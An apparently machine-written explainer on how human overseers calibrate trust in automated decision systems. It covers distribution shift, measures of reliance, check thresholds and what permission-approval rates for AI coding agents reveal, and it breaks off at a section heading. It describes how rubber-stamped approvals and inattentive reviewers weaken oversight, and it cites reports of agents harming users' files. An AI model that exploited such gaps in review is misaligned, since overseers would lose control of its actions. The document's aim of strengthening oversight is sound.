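# How people calibrate their trust in automated decisions when conditions change

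## Automated decisions, their overseers and changing conditions

An automated decision system is software that takes in the facts of a case and produces a decision about it. Banks use such systems to score applicants for credit, hospitals to help with diagnosis, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The organisation that installs one usually puts an overseer in charge of it, who can reject its decisions, stop it or undo what it has done. How well this works depends a good deal on what the overseer believes about the system. Overseers who overestimate it let mistakes through, and those who underestimate it reject good decisions along with bad ones.

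Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, have treated trust in automated decisions as a problem of calibration since the 1980s. Roughly, an overseer's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in the kind of case at hand. This is difficult mainly because a good record comes from particular cases, decided by a particular version of the system, and both can change while the overseer's confidence stays the same.

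### Advising and acting

A hypothetical insurer uses software to assess whether to pay household claims. The insurer can set up the software to advise, so that a recommendation appears on an examiner's screen and nothing happens until the examiner acts. Or it can let the software send the payment or refusal letter itself unless the examiner stops it. Under the second arrangement, the software has decision authority, meaning permission to act within a stated scope (for example, household claims up to £50,000) without prior human approval. Engineers grade the arrangements in between as levels of automation.

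Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, call the two roles cooperation (taking a system's advice) and delegation (overseeing a system that acts by itself). They surveyed 96 publications that tested ways of calibrating people's trust. Studies of decision aids covered every area of application, from baggage screening to medicine, while studies of delegation mostly involved self-driving vehicles, plus one in which a computer player took over the video game Pong. None of the 96 was a field study. Most of this evidence therefore comes from people taking advice, in laboratories and on online panels, and it may carry over imperfectly to someone watching a system that acts by itself. Wischnewski and colleagues also point out that cooperation can turn into delegation when users become passive. For example, an examiner who clicks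 "accept" on every recommendation is, in practice, letting the system act by itself.

An overseer can intervene before, during or after an automated system acts. Beforehand, the overseer can approve or reject a proposed action. For example, a letter refusing a claim may wait in a queue until an examiner releases it. While the system is running, the overseer can interrupt it by halting a batch of payments or switching the whole system off. Afterwards, the overseer can reverse a decision, for example by reopening a refused claim and paying it. Rejecting, interrupting and reversing are all overrides. Approval takes some attention for every case, interruption requires noticing a problem in time, and reversal works only when someone can still undo the decision's effects. Paying a wrongly refused claim late only partly makes up for the refusal if the family has already spent the winter in a damp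 house.

European law requires some of these powers. Under the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. These duties have yet to take effect for the main group of high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

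### Trust, confidence and reliance

A stop button helps only if somebody presses it at the right time, and trust is the usual explanation for whether people do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

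Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, which draws on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An overseer relies on a system by letting its decision stand, whatever the reason. Lee and See thought that earlier definitions of trust, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or even as the state of being vulnerable, confused these separate things. A researcher who uses one word for both trust and reliance cannot tell whether an operator left the machine running because they thought well of it or because they had a heavy workload.

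Confidence is narrower than trust. It is the probability a person assigns to the system deciding correctly in a stated class of cases, so an examiner may be 95% confident about broken windows and only 70% confident about subsidence. It belongs with the beliefs at the start of Lee and See's chain. Unlike trust, confidence does not take the stakes into account. Two examiners may both be 95% confident in the system but trust it differently if only one of them is accountable for the refusals.

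People can rely on a machine without trusting it much. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a task in which participants chose a helper and then searched for a red circle in an overhead image. A "commander" always pointed the right way but took five seconds to answer. An automated assistant answered at once but pointed to a random spot in 30% of trials. A participant in a hurry could sensibly pick the assistant while holding a low opinion of it. In the paper's model, people choose automation when they expect it to do better than the alternatives, so reliance depends on the alternatives as well as the machine. Reliance takes even less when a system acts unless stopped, because an examiner with a full queue relies on every decision they have no time to open.

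People also sometimes trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but lacks the time to engage it.

Researchers describe inappropriate reliance with two terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as one example of misuse. Its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and by their account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

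According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. People then learn to ignore the alarm. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which health workers took many alarms to be false and disregarded them. This is reasonable when the alarms are false, but workers may miss a real one. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

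A person can begin to misuse automation without changing in any way. Lee and See say misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate the assumptions the automation depends on. The crew of the Royal Majesty may have relied on the navigation system exactly as they had on earlier voyages, when doing so was sound.

### What can change

One such assumption is that new cases resemble old ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or judged on and the cases it now handles. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found half a dozen names in use for this idea and proposed a formal definition. In their definition, x stands for the facts of a case, y for the right decision on it, and P(x, y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. There is a shift whenever P(x, y) differs between the training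 cases and the cases handled in use.

The same quantity splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(y | x) is the probability that decision y is right for a case with facts x, and P(x | y) is the probability of facts x among the cases for which y is right. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these probabilities changes while the one paired with it stays fixed.

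| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | An example in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of cases | The right decision for any given set of facts | The insurer begins to cover holiday cottages, and claims arrive from buildings that stand empty all winter. |
| Label shift | P(y), the rate of bad cases | What good and bad cases look like | A fraud ring triples the share of false claims, which resemble the false claims of other years. |
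| Concept shift | P(y given x), the link between facts and right decision | The mix of cases | A court strikes out an exclusion for slow leaks, and claims that deserved refusal in May deserve payment in June. |

Covariate shift leaves the right answer for each claim unchanged, but it can still cause errors because the system learned those answers only for the sorts of claim in its training data and has to extrapolate to the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Covariate shift can also improve accuracy, if the new mix contains more of the claims the system handles well.

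Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest kind of shift to deal with. In its pure form, it also doesn't change the incoming cases. Claims about slow leaks look the same in June as they did in May, so an examiner who watches only incoming claims can't see the change, which appears in the outcomes or in news from the court. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) identifies a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common cause.

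Real changes usually span more than one row of the table. A recession could bring an insurer new kinds of claim and a higher rate of dishonest claims in the same month. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such mixtures aside because they considered them rarer than the pure kinds and too hard to solve. The view that they are rare now looks doubtful. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that contains both.

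Researchers who study people working with AI have often left out changing conditions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, observe that earlier experiments typically split one dataset at random, trained the system on one part and showed participants cases from the other. The test cases therefore resemble the training cases, which makes the system look better and gives people little chance to catch its mistakes. Liu, Lai and Tan added cases from outside the training data. In one illustration, a model that predicts reoffending is trained only on older defendants and then has to judge younger ones.

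A case can be unfamiliar to a system and still fall within the conditions it was designed to operate in, which engineers of autonomous vehicles call its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign is outside the domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it. The car's software may still fail on the rare sign because it appeared in too few training images. An overseer who checks only whether a case is within the domain will miss this risk.

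Changes in the system also matter to an overseer, even when the cases stay the same. Hodge and colleagues note that the behaviour of autonomous systems changes over their lifetime, for instance because of faults or cyberattacks. Developers also change it deliberately through software updates. If the insurer installs a new version, the record that the examiners remember is the old version's, and the new one may be better on most claims and worse on a few.

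The other is a change in how much harm an error does. Wrongly refusing a claim for a cracked window is a nuisance, but wrongly refusing one from a family whose house is uninhabitable is much worse, even if the system is right equally often on both. Because the probability of error is the same, there is no reason for the overseer's confidence to change, but the overseer may now want more confidence before letting a decision stand. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point to a close relation between label shift and cost-sensitive learning, a branch of machine learning that treats some errors as worse than others. In fraud detection, for example, doubling the odds that a claim is false moves the best threshold between paying and refusing by the same amount as doubling the harm of paying a false claim relative to refusing an honest one.

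### The insurer and the flood

The hypothetical insurer lets its system act unless an examiner stops it. The system decides 500 household claims an hour, about one every seven seconds. It is right on 95% of them, meaning it reaches the decision a careful examiner would reach with all the facts and plenty of time. The examiners who oversee it can require prior approval again for any class of claims, halt the system, or reopen a claim after the decision has gone out.

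Then a river floods several towns. The system receives claims of a kind it has rarely processed, for silt in the wiring and sewage in ground-floor rooms, many of them from the same streets and the same night. Because they are household claims below the £50,000 limit, the system has the authority to decide them, and it continues at the same pace. It decides 80% of these unfamiliar claims correctly, but the examiners' screens don't show that figure.

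## What makes confidence in a system calibrated

An examiner who still gives the insurer's system a 95% chance of being right on a flood claim is 15 points too confident. The same 95% may be too low for cracked-window claims. A figure that is right for the system as a whole can therefore be far off for particular kinds of claim.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a machine's abilities. Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when trust reflects the abilities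 of the machine's particular functions or modes. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in ability from moment to moment, including those caused by a change in the situation.

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, which makes calibration hard to establish. A trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 95% because the scales are different. Wischnewski and colleagues included only studies that compared trust with the system's actual ability in their survey, but a study could do this by checking that people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This shows that trust rises with reliability, but not that it is at the right level. Confidence avoids this problem because it can be expressed as a probability, which researchers can compare directly with the system's accuracy.

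Suppose the insurer handled only three types of claim before the flood, and two examiners, Anna and Tom, stated their confidence in the system for each type.

| Type of claim | Share of claims | System is right | Anna's confidence | Tom's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken windows | 60% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Burst pipes | 30% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Subsidence | 10% | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| All claims | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

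Both examiners' confidence is right on average but wrong for every type. Anna's confidence lacks functional specificity because she applies one figure to the whole system. Tom ranks the types correctly, but his resolution is poor because his confidence varies by only 4 points across types, while the system's accuracy varies by 16.

At 500 claims an hour, the system makes about 25 errors, 22 of them on claims for pipes or subsidence. If Anna spreads her checks evenly over all claims, she spends three-fifths of them on window claims, which contain only 3 of the errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, applies functional specificity to the problem of deciding where to check. Lawyers can verify a tool's output in proportion to the risk only if they know which tasks the tool does well and which it does badly.

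Confidence that is right on average can also become wrong when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that after a dry summer, subsidence makes up 40% of claims, with windows and pipes at 30% each. The system is no worse at any type of claim, but its overall accuracy falls to about 90%, so Anna is now overconfident on average too. Someone who knew the accuracy rate for each of the three types could calculate the new average by reweighting them. This wouldn't work for the flood claims, because they are a new type and their rate is unknown.

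### Appropriate reliance

Most researchers consider reliance on a system appropriate if a person accepts its output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that people have to be able to tell right advice from wrong. By its account, users who simply comply with an accurate system may get good results, but they aren't relying on it appropriately.

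People can score higher on appropriate reliance just by accepting more advice. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a person accepts a share a of its advice at random, they will accept correct advice or reject incorrect advice in a share 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) of cases. This is 50% for someone who accepts half of the advice and 75% for someone who accepts all of it, although neither can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. The way the advice was presented changed how often participants followed it, and following it more raised their appropriate reliance, but they got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

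Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the standard because it depends on hindsight. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by that standard accepting the prediction was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the cases apart.

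Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let anyone see when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, both accept the AI's answer exactly when it is correct and otherwise solve the problem themselves. They rely on the AI equally well by the usual standard, but Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake gets 55%.

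Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which treats accepting a recommendation as appropriate if the AI is expected to do better than the person. This definition doesn't specify what information the expectation should use. If it uses only past performance, people will always follow whichever has the better record, the AI or their own judgment, and so can never do better than that one alone. To do better, they have to use information about the particular case. For example, experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow, where they know it often fails.

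### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement. They point out that the usual standard can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers classify the errors in such experiments, they often find that most came from accepting the AI's mistakes, which suggests that people follow it too much. Guo and colleagues also object that the standard ignores how much is lost, since following the wrong adviser hardly matters if both were about equally likely to be right.

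Their framework has a decision-maker choose between a human recommendation and an AI recommendation. Often the same person makes the human recommendation and the final decision, so an experiment has to record what each participant would have decided before seeing the AI's advice. The reliance level is the probability of following the AI when the two recommendations differ:

reliance level = Pr(decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's recommendation)

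Cases of agreement drop out because the choice shows nothing about whom the person followed.

Guo and colleagues then compare four payoffs. The rational baseline, R₀, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better. The rational benchmark, R, is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and knows how likely each is to be right. This decision-maker doesn't know the answer and so makes mistakes too, which means that comparing people with it doesn't rely on hindsight. The ideal decision-maker's level of reliance is the appropriate one, so people who follow the AI more often over-rely on it and people who follow it less often under-rely on it. B is the payoff that real people achieve. The mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ, is the best payoff possible for someone who follows the AI as often as those people do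 but chooses the best cases for doing so.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two recommendations could add, and it serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Psychologists also separate the two using signal detection theory, which doesn't require assigning a payoff to each outcome.

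Suppose the insurer's system only advises, and an examiner records her own decision on each claim before seeing the system's. They disagree on 100 claims. Each decision is to pay or refuse, so exactly one of them is right on each of these claims. A right decision earns one point.

| | Burst pipes | Subsidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 60 | 40 |
| System is right | 48 | 12 |
| Examiner is right | 12 | 28 |
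| Examiner follows the system | 50 | 20 |

Always following the system scores 60 points and always following the examiner scores 40, so the baseline is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the system on pipes and the examiner on subsidence, which gives a benchmark of 48 + 28 = 76 points and a reliance level of 60%. The real examiner follows the system 70 times, so she over-relies on it. Someone who followed it 70 times but chose the best cases would follow it on all the pipe claims and 10 of the subsidence claims, and could expect 48 + 3 + 21 = 72 points. The examiner follows it on 50 pipe claims and 20 subsidence claims. If she chooses at random within each type, she can expect 40 + 2 + 6 + 14 = 62 points.

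Her reliance loss is therefore 4/16, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is 10/16, or 62.5%. By the usual standard she made 38 errors, but the ideal decision-maker would also have made 24, so only 14 were avoidable. Ten of those 14 came from following the system on the wrong claims. Because 24 of her 38 errors were over-reliance and 14 were under-reliance, a manager might tell her to trust the system less, but lowering her reliance level to the ideal 60% wouldn't help if she then chose claims at random. She would expect 52 points, fewer than if she had always followed the system.

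Payoffs also account for unequal stakes. On average, the examiner makes 8 fewer correct decisions by following the system on subsidence and 6 fewer by rejecting it on pipes. If a subsidence decision matters ten times as much as a pipe decision, the weighted losses are 80 and 6.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and in some cases reached different conclusions. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better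 than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little from their opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with free text. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed data as the whole truth, so when a case appears only once, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which recommendation was right. This hindsight makes the benchmark too high. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions held. The framework is also limited to choices between two recommendations, and it doesn't show whether discrimination loss comes from misjudging the AI or the person.

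### When a decision is worth checking

An examiner overseeing an autonomous system usually has no opinion of her own about a claim until she opens it. She first has to decide whether opening it is worth her time.

Let e be the system's error rate on a class of claims, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. Without a check, the expected cost of a decision is eL. With one, it is c + e(1 − d)L, because the insurer pays for the check and for the errors the reviewer misses. Checking is cheaper when

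edL > c, or equivalently e > c/(dL)

If an error costs 20 times as much as a check and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, then L = 20, c = 1 and d = 0.8, so the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%.

| Error rate | Cost per decision if the system runs unchecked | Cost per decision with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all claims before the flood) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20% (flood claims) | 4.0 | 1.8 |

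In 1986, the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule of this form for factory parts, in effect with d = 1. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for deciding when a person should review software's readings of documents such as invoices and bank statements.

This rule lets us calculate the cost of Anna's and Tom's mistakes. Anna believes the error rate is 5% on every type of claim, so she checks nothing, and 500 claims cost the insurer 500. Tom estimates 4% for windows, 6% for pipes and 8% for subsidence, so he checks only subsidence, and the cost is 414. An examiner who knew the true rates (1%, 9% and 17%) would check pipes and subsidence, at a cost of 348. Anna and Tom both overestimate the error rate for windows, but this adds no cost because their estimates, like the true rate, are below the threshold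 for checking.

An examiner can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate exceeds about 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from just under a minute at 1% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

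Above the threshold, a calibrated worker who checks for the optimal time lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85%, however accurate the system is. A better system saves time but doesn't improve the final work, because the worker checks less. Underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. If a worker believes the rate is ten times lower than it is, the expected loss is 6.7 times the average time needed to find an error. If the worker believes it is ten times higher, the expected loss is 1.4 times that search time. The exact figures depend on the exponential search, but Lijo proves that overtrust never slows the worker down and never reduces missed errors, whatever the pattern of detection. Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer in place of people. When given an error rate one-tenth of the true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer figures out of 9 and let an error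 through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when given the true rate.

The simple threshold is correct only if reviewers never introduce errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, however, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If the insurer's reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions, and each of these reversals also costs 20, the threshold rises from 6.25% to about 8.5%.

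The threshold also leaves out the delay that each review causes for the claims behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this feedback, in which reviews add to the queue, a longer queue raises the cost of a reviewer's time, and the threshold for review rises. After the flood, the insurer's queue might raise the cost of a check from 1 to 4, which would put the threshold at 25%. Flood claims have an error rate of 20%, so they would then go unchecked even though they are the claims the system handles worst. Hiring more examiners could be better than accepting that result.

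Finally, the formula gives every check the same value, which is wrong when errors are related. If the system misreads silt damage in the same way on hundreds of claims, the combined harm may be greater than the sum of the individual losses, because a whole town is left without repairs at once. But an examiner who finds the mistake in one claim can also prevent it in the others. The first few checks on an unfamiliar type of claim are therefore worth more than the formula suggests.

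### Luck, catastrophe and groundless confidence

A system can be right by luck. Suppose the insurer's system refuses a claim because it misread a date, and the claim turns out to be fraudulent. By the usual standard, an examiner who let the refusal stand relied on the system appropriately. One lucky decision doesn't matter much for her confidence, which concerns a whole class of claims, but luck can also make a short record misleading. A system that is right on 80% of flood claims has about an 11% chance of getting the first ten right, and even then her confidence should match the 80%.

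Luck is a bigger problem when the system's whole record depends on it. The system may have learned to refuse leak claims that include an invoice from a particular plumber because that plumber inflated bills. While the plumber is in business, the system is right on 95% of claims, and 95% confidence is calibrated. When an honest firm buys the business and keeps its name, those refusals become wrong, and the examiner could not have foreseen this from the earlier record of right and wrong decisions.

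Rare catastrophes are a problem for any measure based on how often a system is right. If a system has one catastrophic failure per million decisions, and that failure costs 2 million, as much as 100,000 ordinary errors, it adds an expected cost of 2 per decision, twice what ordinary errors add. At 500 claims an hour, the failure would happen about once in 2,000 working hours, or roughly a year, and a given year would have a 37% chance of passing without one. After such a year, an examiner who was 95% confident in the system would be almost perfectly calibrated but would underestimate the expected cost by two-thirds.

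Auditing more cases lowers the upper bound on a system's error rate only slowly, and Lonkar stresses that the bound stays above zero even when the audits find no errors. By Lijo's rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most q takes about 3/q audited cases without an error, or about 3 million for a rate of one in a million. An insurer worried about such rare failures needs a cap on how much the system can pay out before a person checks it, or other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

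Confidence can also be accurate without good grounds. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts an AI because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, so this trust may never be mistaken. It is still unwarranted, because the user would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface.

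Confidence can be calibrated without being warranted, though researchers often treat the two words as synonyms. An examiner who is 95% confident in a system because its dashboard looks professional is calibrated as long as the system is right 95% of the time. But her confidence will stay at 95% when a new version with the same dashboard is right only 80% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

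A good track record is a better reason to trust a system than a dashboard is. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on a system's behaviour as essentially trust in how someone evaluated it. That trust, however, carries over to new cases only if they resemble the ones in the evaluation. An examiner whose confidence in a system comes from years of window and burst-pipe claims has good reason to trust it on those claims, but very little reason to trust it on a claim for sewage in a ground-floor room.

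### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly judges that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Benk and Sokol think that even if the hiker's trust in the tool was perfectly calibrated, we would learn little from that about whether the decision was good.

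Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the system with, and large-world problems often have none. It also requires fixed goals, but advice can change what a person wants. Trusting a tool is also only one strategy among several. A hiker in fog, for example, could wait for it to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience, and asking only whether to trust a recommendation leaves out those options. Benk and Sokol want tools that help people work out their goals and choose a strategy as well as pick an option. In their view, better mathematics like that of Guo and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because it works only once the decision problem is settled.

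Calibration can still account for part of the hiker's trouble. Jacovi and colleagues argue that people trust an AI to keep a particular contract, and that researchers should state what that contract is. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shortest path, but no reason to trust it to find a safe one. The hiker's trust was not specific enough, and relying on the tool would have counted as a loss if the payoff had included injuries. This explanation works less well if the hiker could not have known beforehand that shelter would matter, which is the kind of case Benk and Sokol have in mind.

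Judging decisions without correct answers also has a drawback. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can judge how well people decide only if they can identify a correct answer to compare the decisions with. Benk and Sokol reply that this requirement rules out the most interesting settings. They would judge a decision by whether its structure fitted the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, but they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

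Benk and Sokol criticize calibration as a general-purpose aim for decision aids but accept it for well-defined problems. Most claims decisions are well defined, because the policy defines what the insurer covers and a careful examiner with all the facts could usually determine what is owed. An insurer that lets software act by itself also has to settle in advance what counts as a correct decision. The objection applies more strongly after the flood, because many families have lost the receipts that the insurer normally asks for. Until somebody decides what proof of ownership is fair to demand from them, those claims have no agreed right answer, so there is no error rate for an examiner's confidence to match.

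## What approvals and overrides reveal

After the flood, suppose the insurer requires prior approval for flood claims, so that each proposed decision waits until an examiner approves or rejects it. A month later, a manager opens the log and finds that Anna approved 97% of them. The manager might reason like this:

1. People approve what they trust.
2. Anna approves 97% of the system's decisions.
3. So Anna trusts the system.

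Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer.

The argument is invalid as it stands. Its first premise is that trust leads to approval, but the conclusion depends on the reverse, that people approve only what they trust. That is false, because people approve things for many other reasons.

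### Other reasons to approve

When an examiner approves a claim without opening it, the approval shows only that her confidence in the system is above some minimum, which depends on the stakes and the effort of checking. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold for checking is an error rate of 6.25%, so an examiner who follows it leaves a claim unopened only if she is at least 93.75% confident in the system. If an error costs just twice as much as a check, the minimum falls to 37.5%, and she could approve everything unread while believing that the system is wrong more often than right.

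In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software developers who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment, and 57% when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Limits on the possible damage were a more common reason than trust.

Checking can also take more effort than a prompt suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so a user who wants to know what they are approving has to open the file and read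 it.

Fatigue and time pressure have the same effect on the log. A third of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters for tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow.

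People who carefully check one part of an agent's work may not check another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This suggests that approval does not always reflect a belief that the action is safe, although heavy users of agents may simply hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

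Finally, a person may have reached the same answer alone. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, criticise researchers who measure trust by how often people agree with a model or switch to its answer. Both rates measure reliance at best, and agreement may be a coincidence. If Anna works out each claim before looking at the system's decision and gets the same result 96 times in 100, those 96 approvals show nothing about her opinion of the system, because she would have approved the same answers from any source. Papantonis and Belle add that someone may also follow a model without trusting it, because they lack the background to decide for themselves.

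Overrides are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to sort 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Three other reasons did not imply that the agent had done anything wrong: users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%).

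The second premise also has problems, because Anthropic's 97% approval rate combines all users and doesn't show that any particular person approves 97% of prompts. The rate leaves out any actions that users have exempted from prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate may therefore include few decisions by the users who trust the agent most or care least.

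### The same rate from different reviewers

Even a complete log of one person's approvals and overrides doesn't show whether their trust is well calibrated. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. One rejects exactly those 30. The other pays no attention and rejects 3% of requests at random, which also comes to about 30.

| | Perfect reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
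|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected, out of 30 | 30 | about 1 |
| Good requests rejected, out of 970 | 0 | about 29 |
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |

Both have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, we need to know which requests were bad. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad requests that a reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects. If π is the share of requests that are bad, then

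rejection rate = πH + (1 − π)F

The log records only the overall rejection rate. If 1% of requests are bad and reviewers reject 3% of all requests, they could be catching any share of the bad ones, from none to all. The share of good requests they wrongly reject would be about 3% if they caught none of the bad ones and about 2% if they caught them all.

An approval rate becomes informative when bad cases are common. Since πH can't exceed the rejection rate, H is at most the rejection rate divided by π. The insurer's system is wrong on 20% of flood claims and Anna rejects 3% of its decisions, so her hit rate is at most 15%, which means she approved at least 85% of the wrong decisions. The manager needs to know the 20% figure to work this out, and it isn't in the approval log.

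Planting a few requests known to be bad would quickly distinguish the two reviewers in the table. With ten such requests, the perfect reviewer would reject all of them, and the inattentive one would have a 74% chance of rejecting none.

### Sensitivity and criterion

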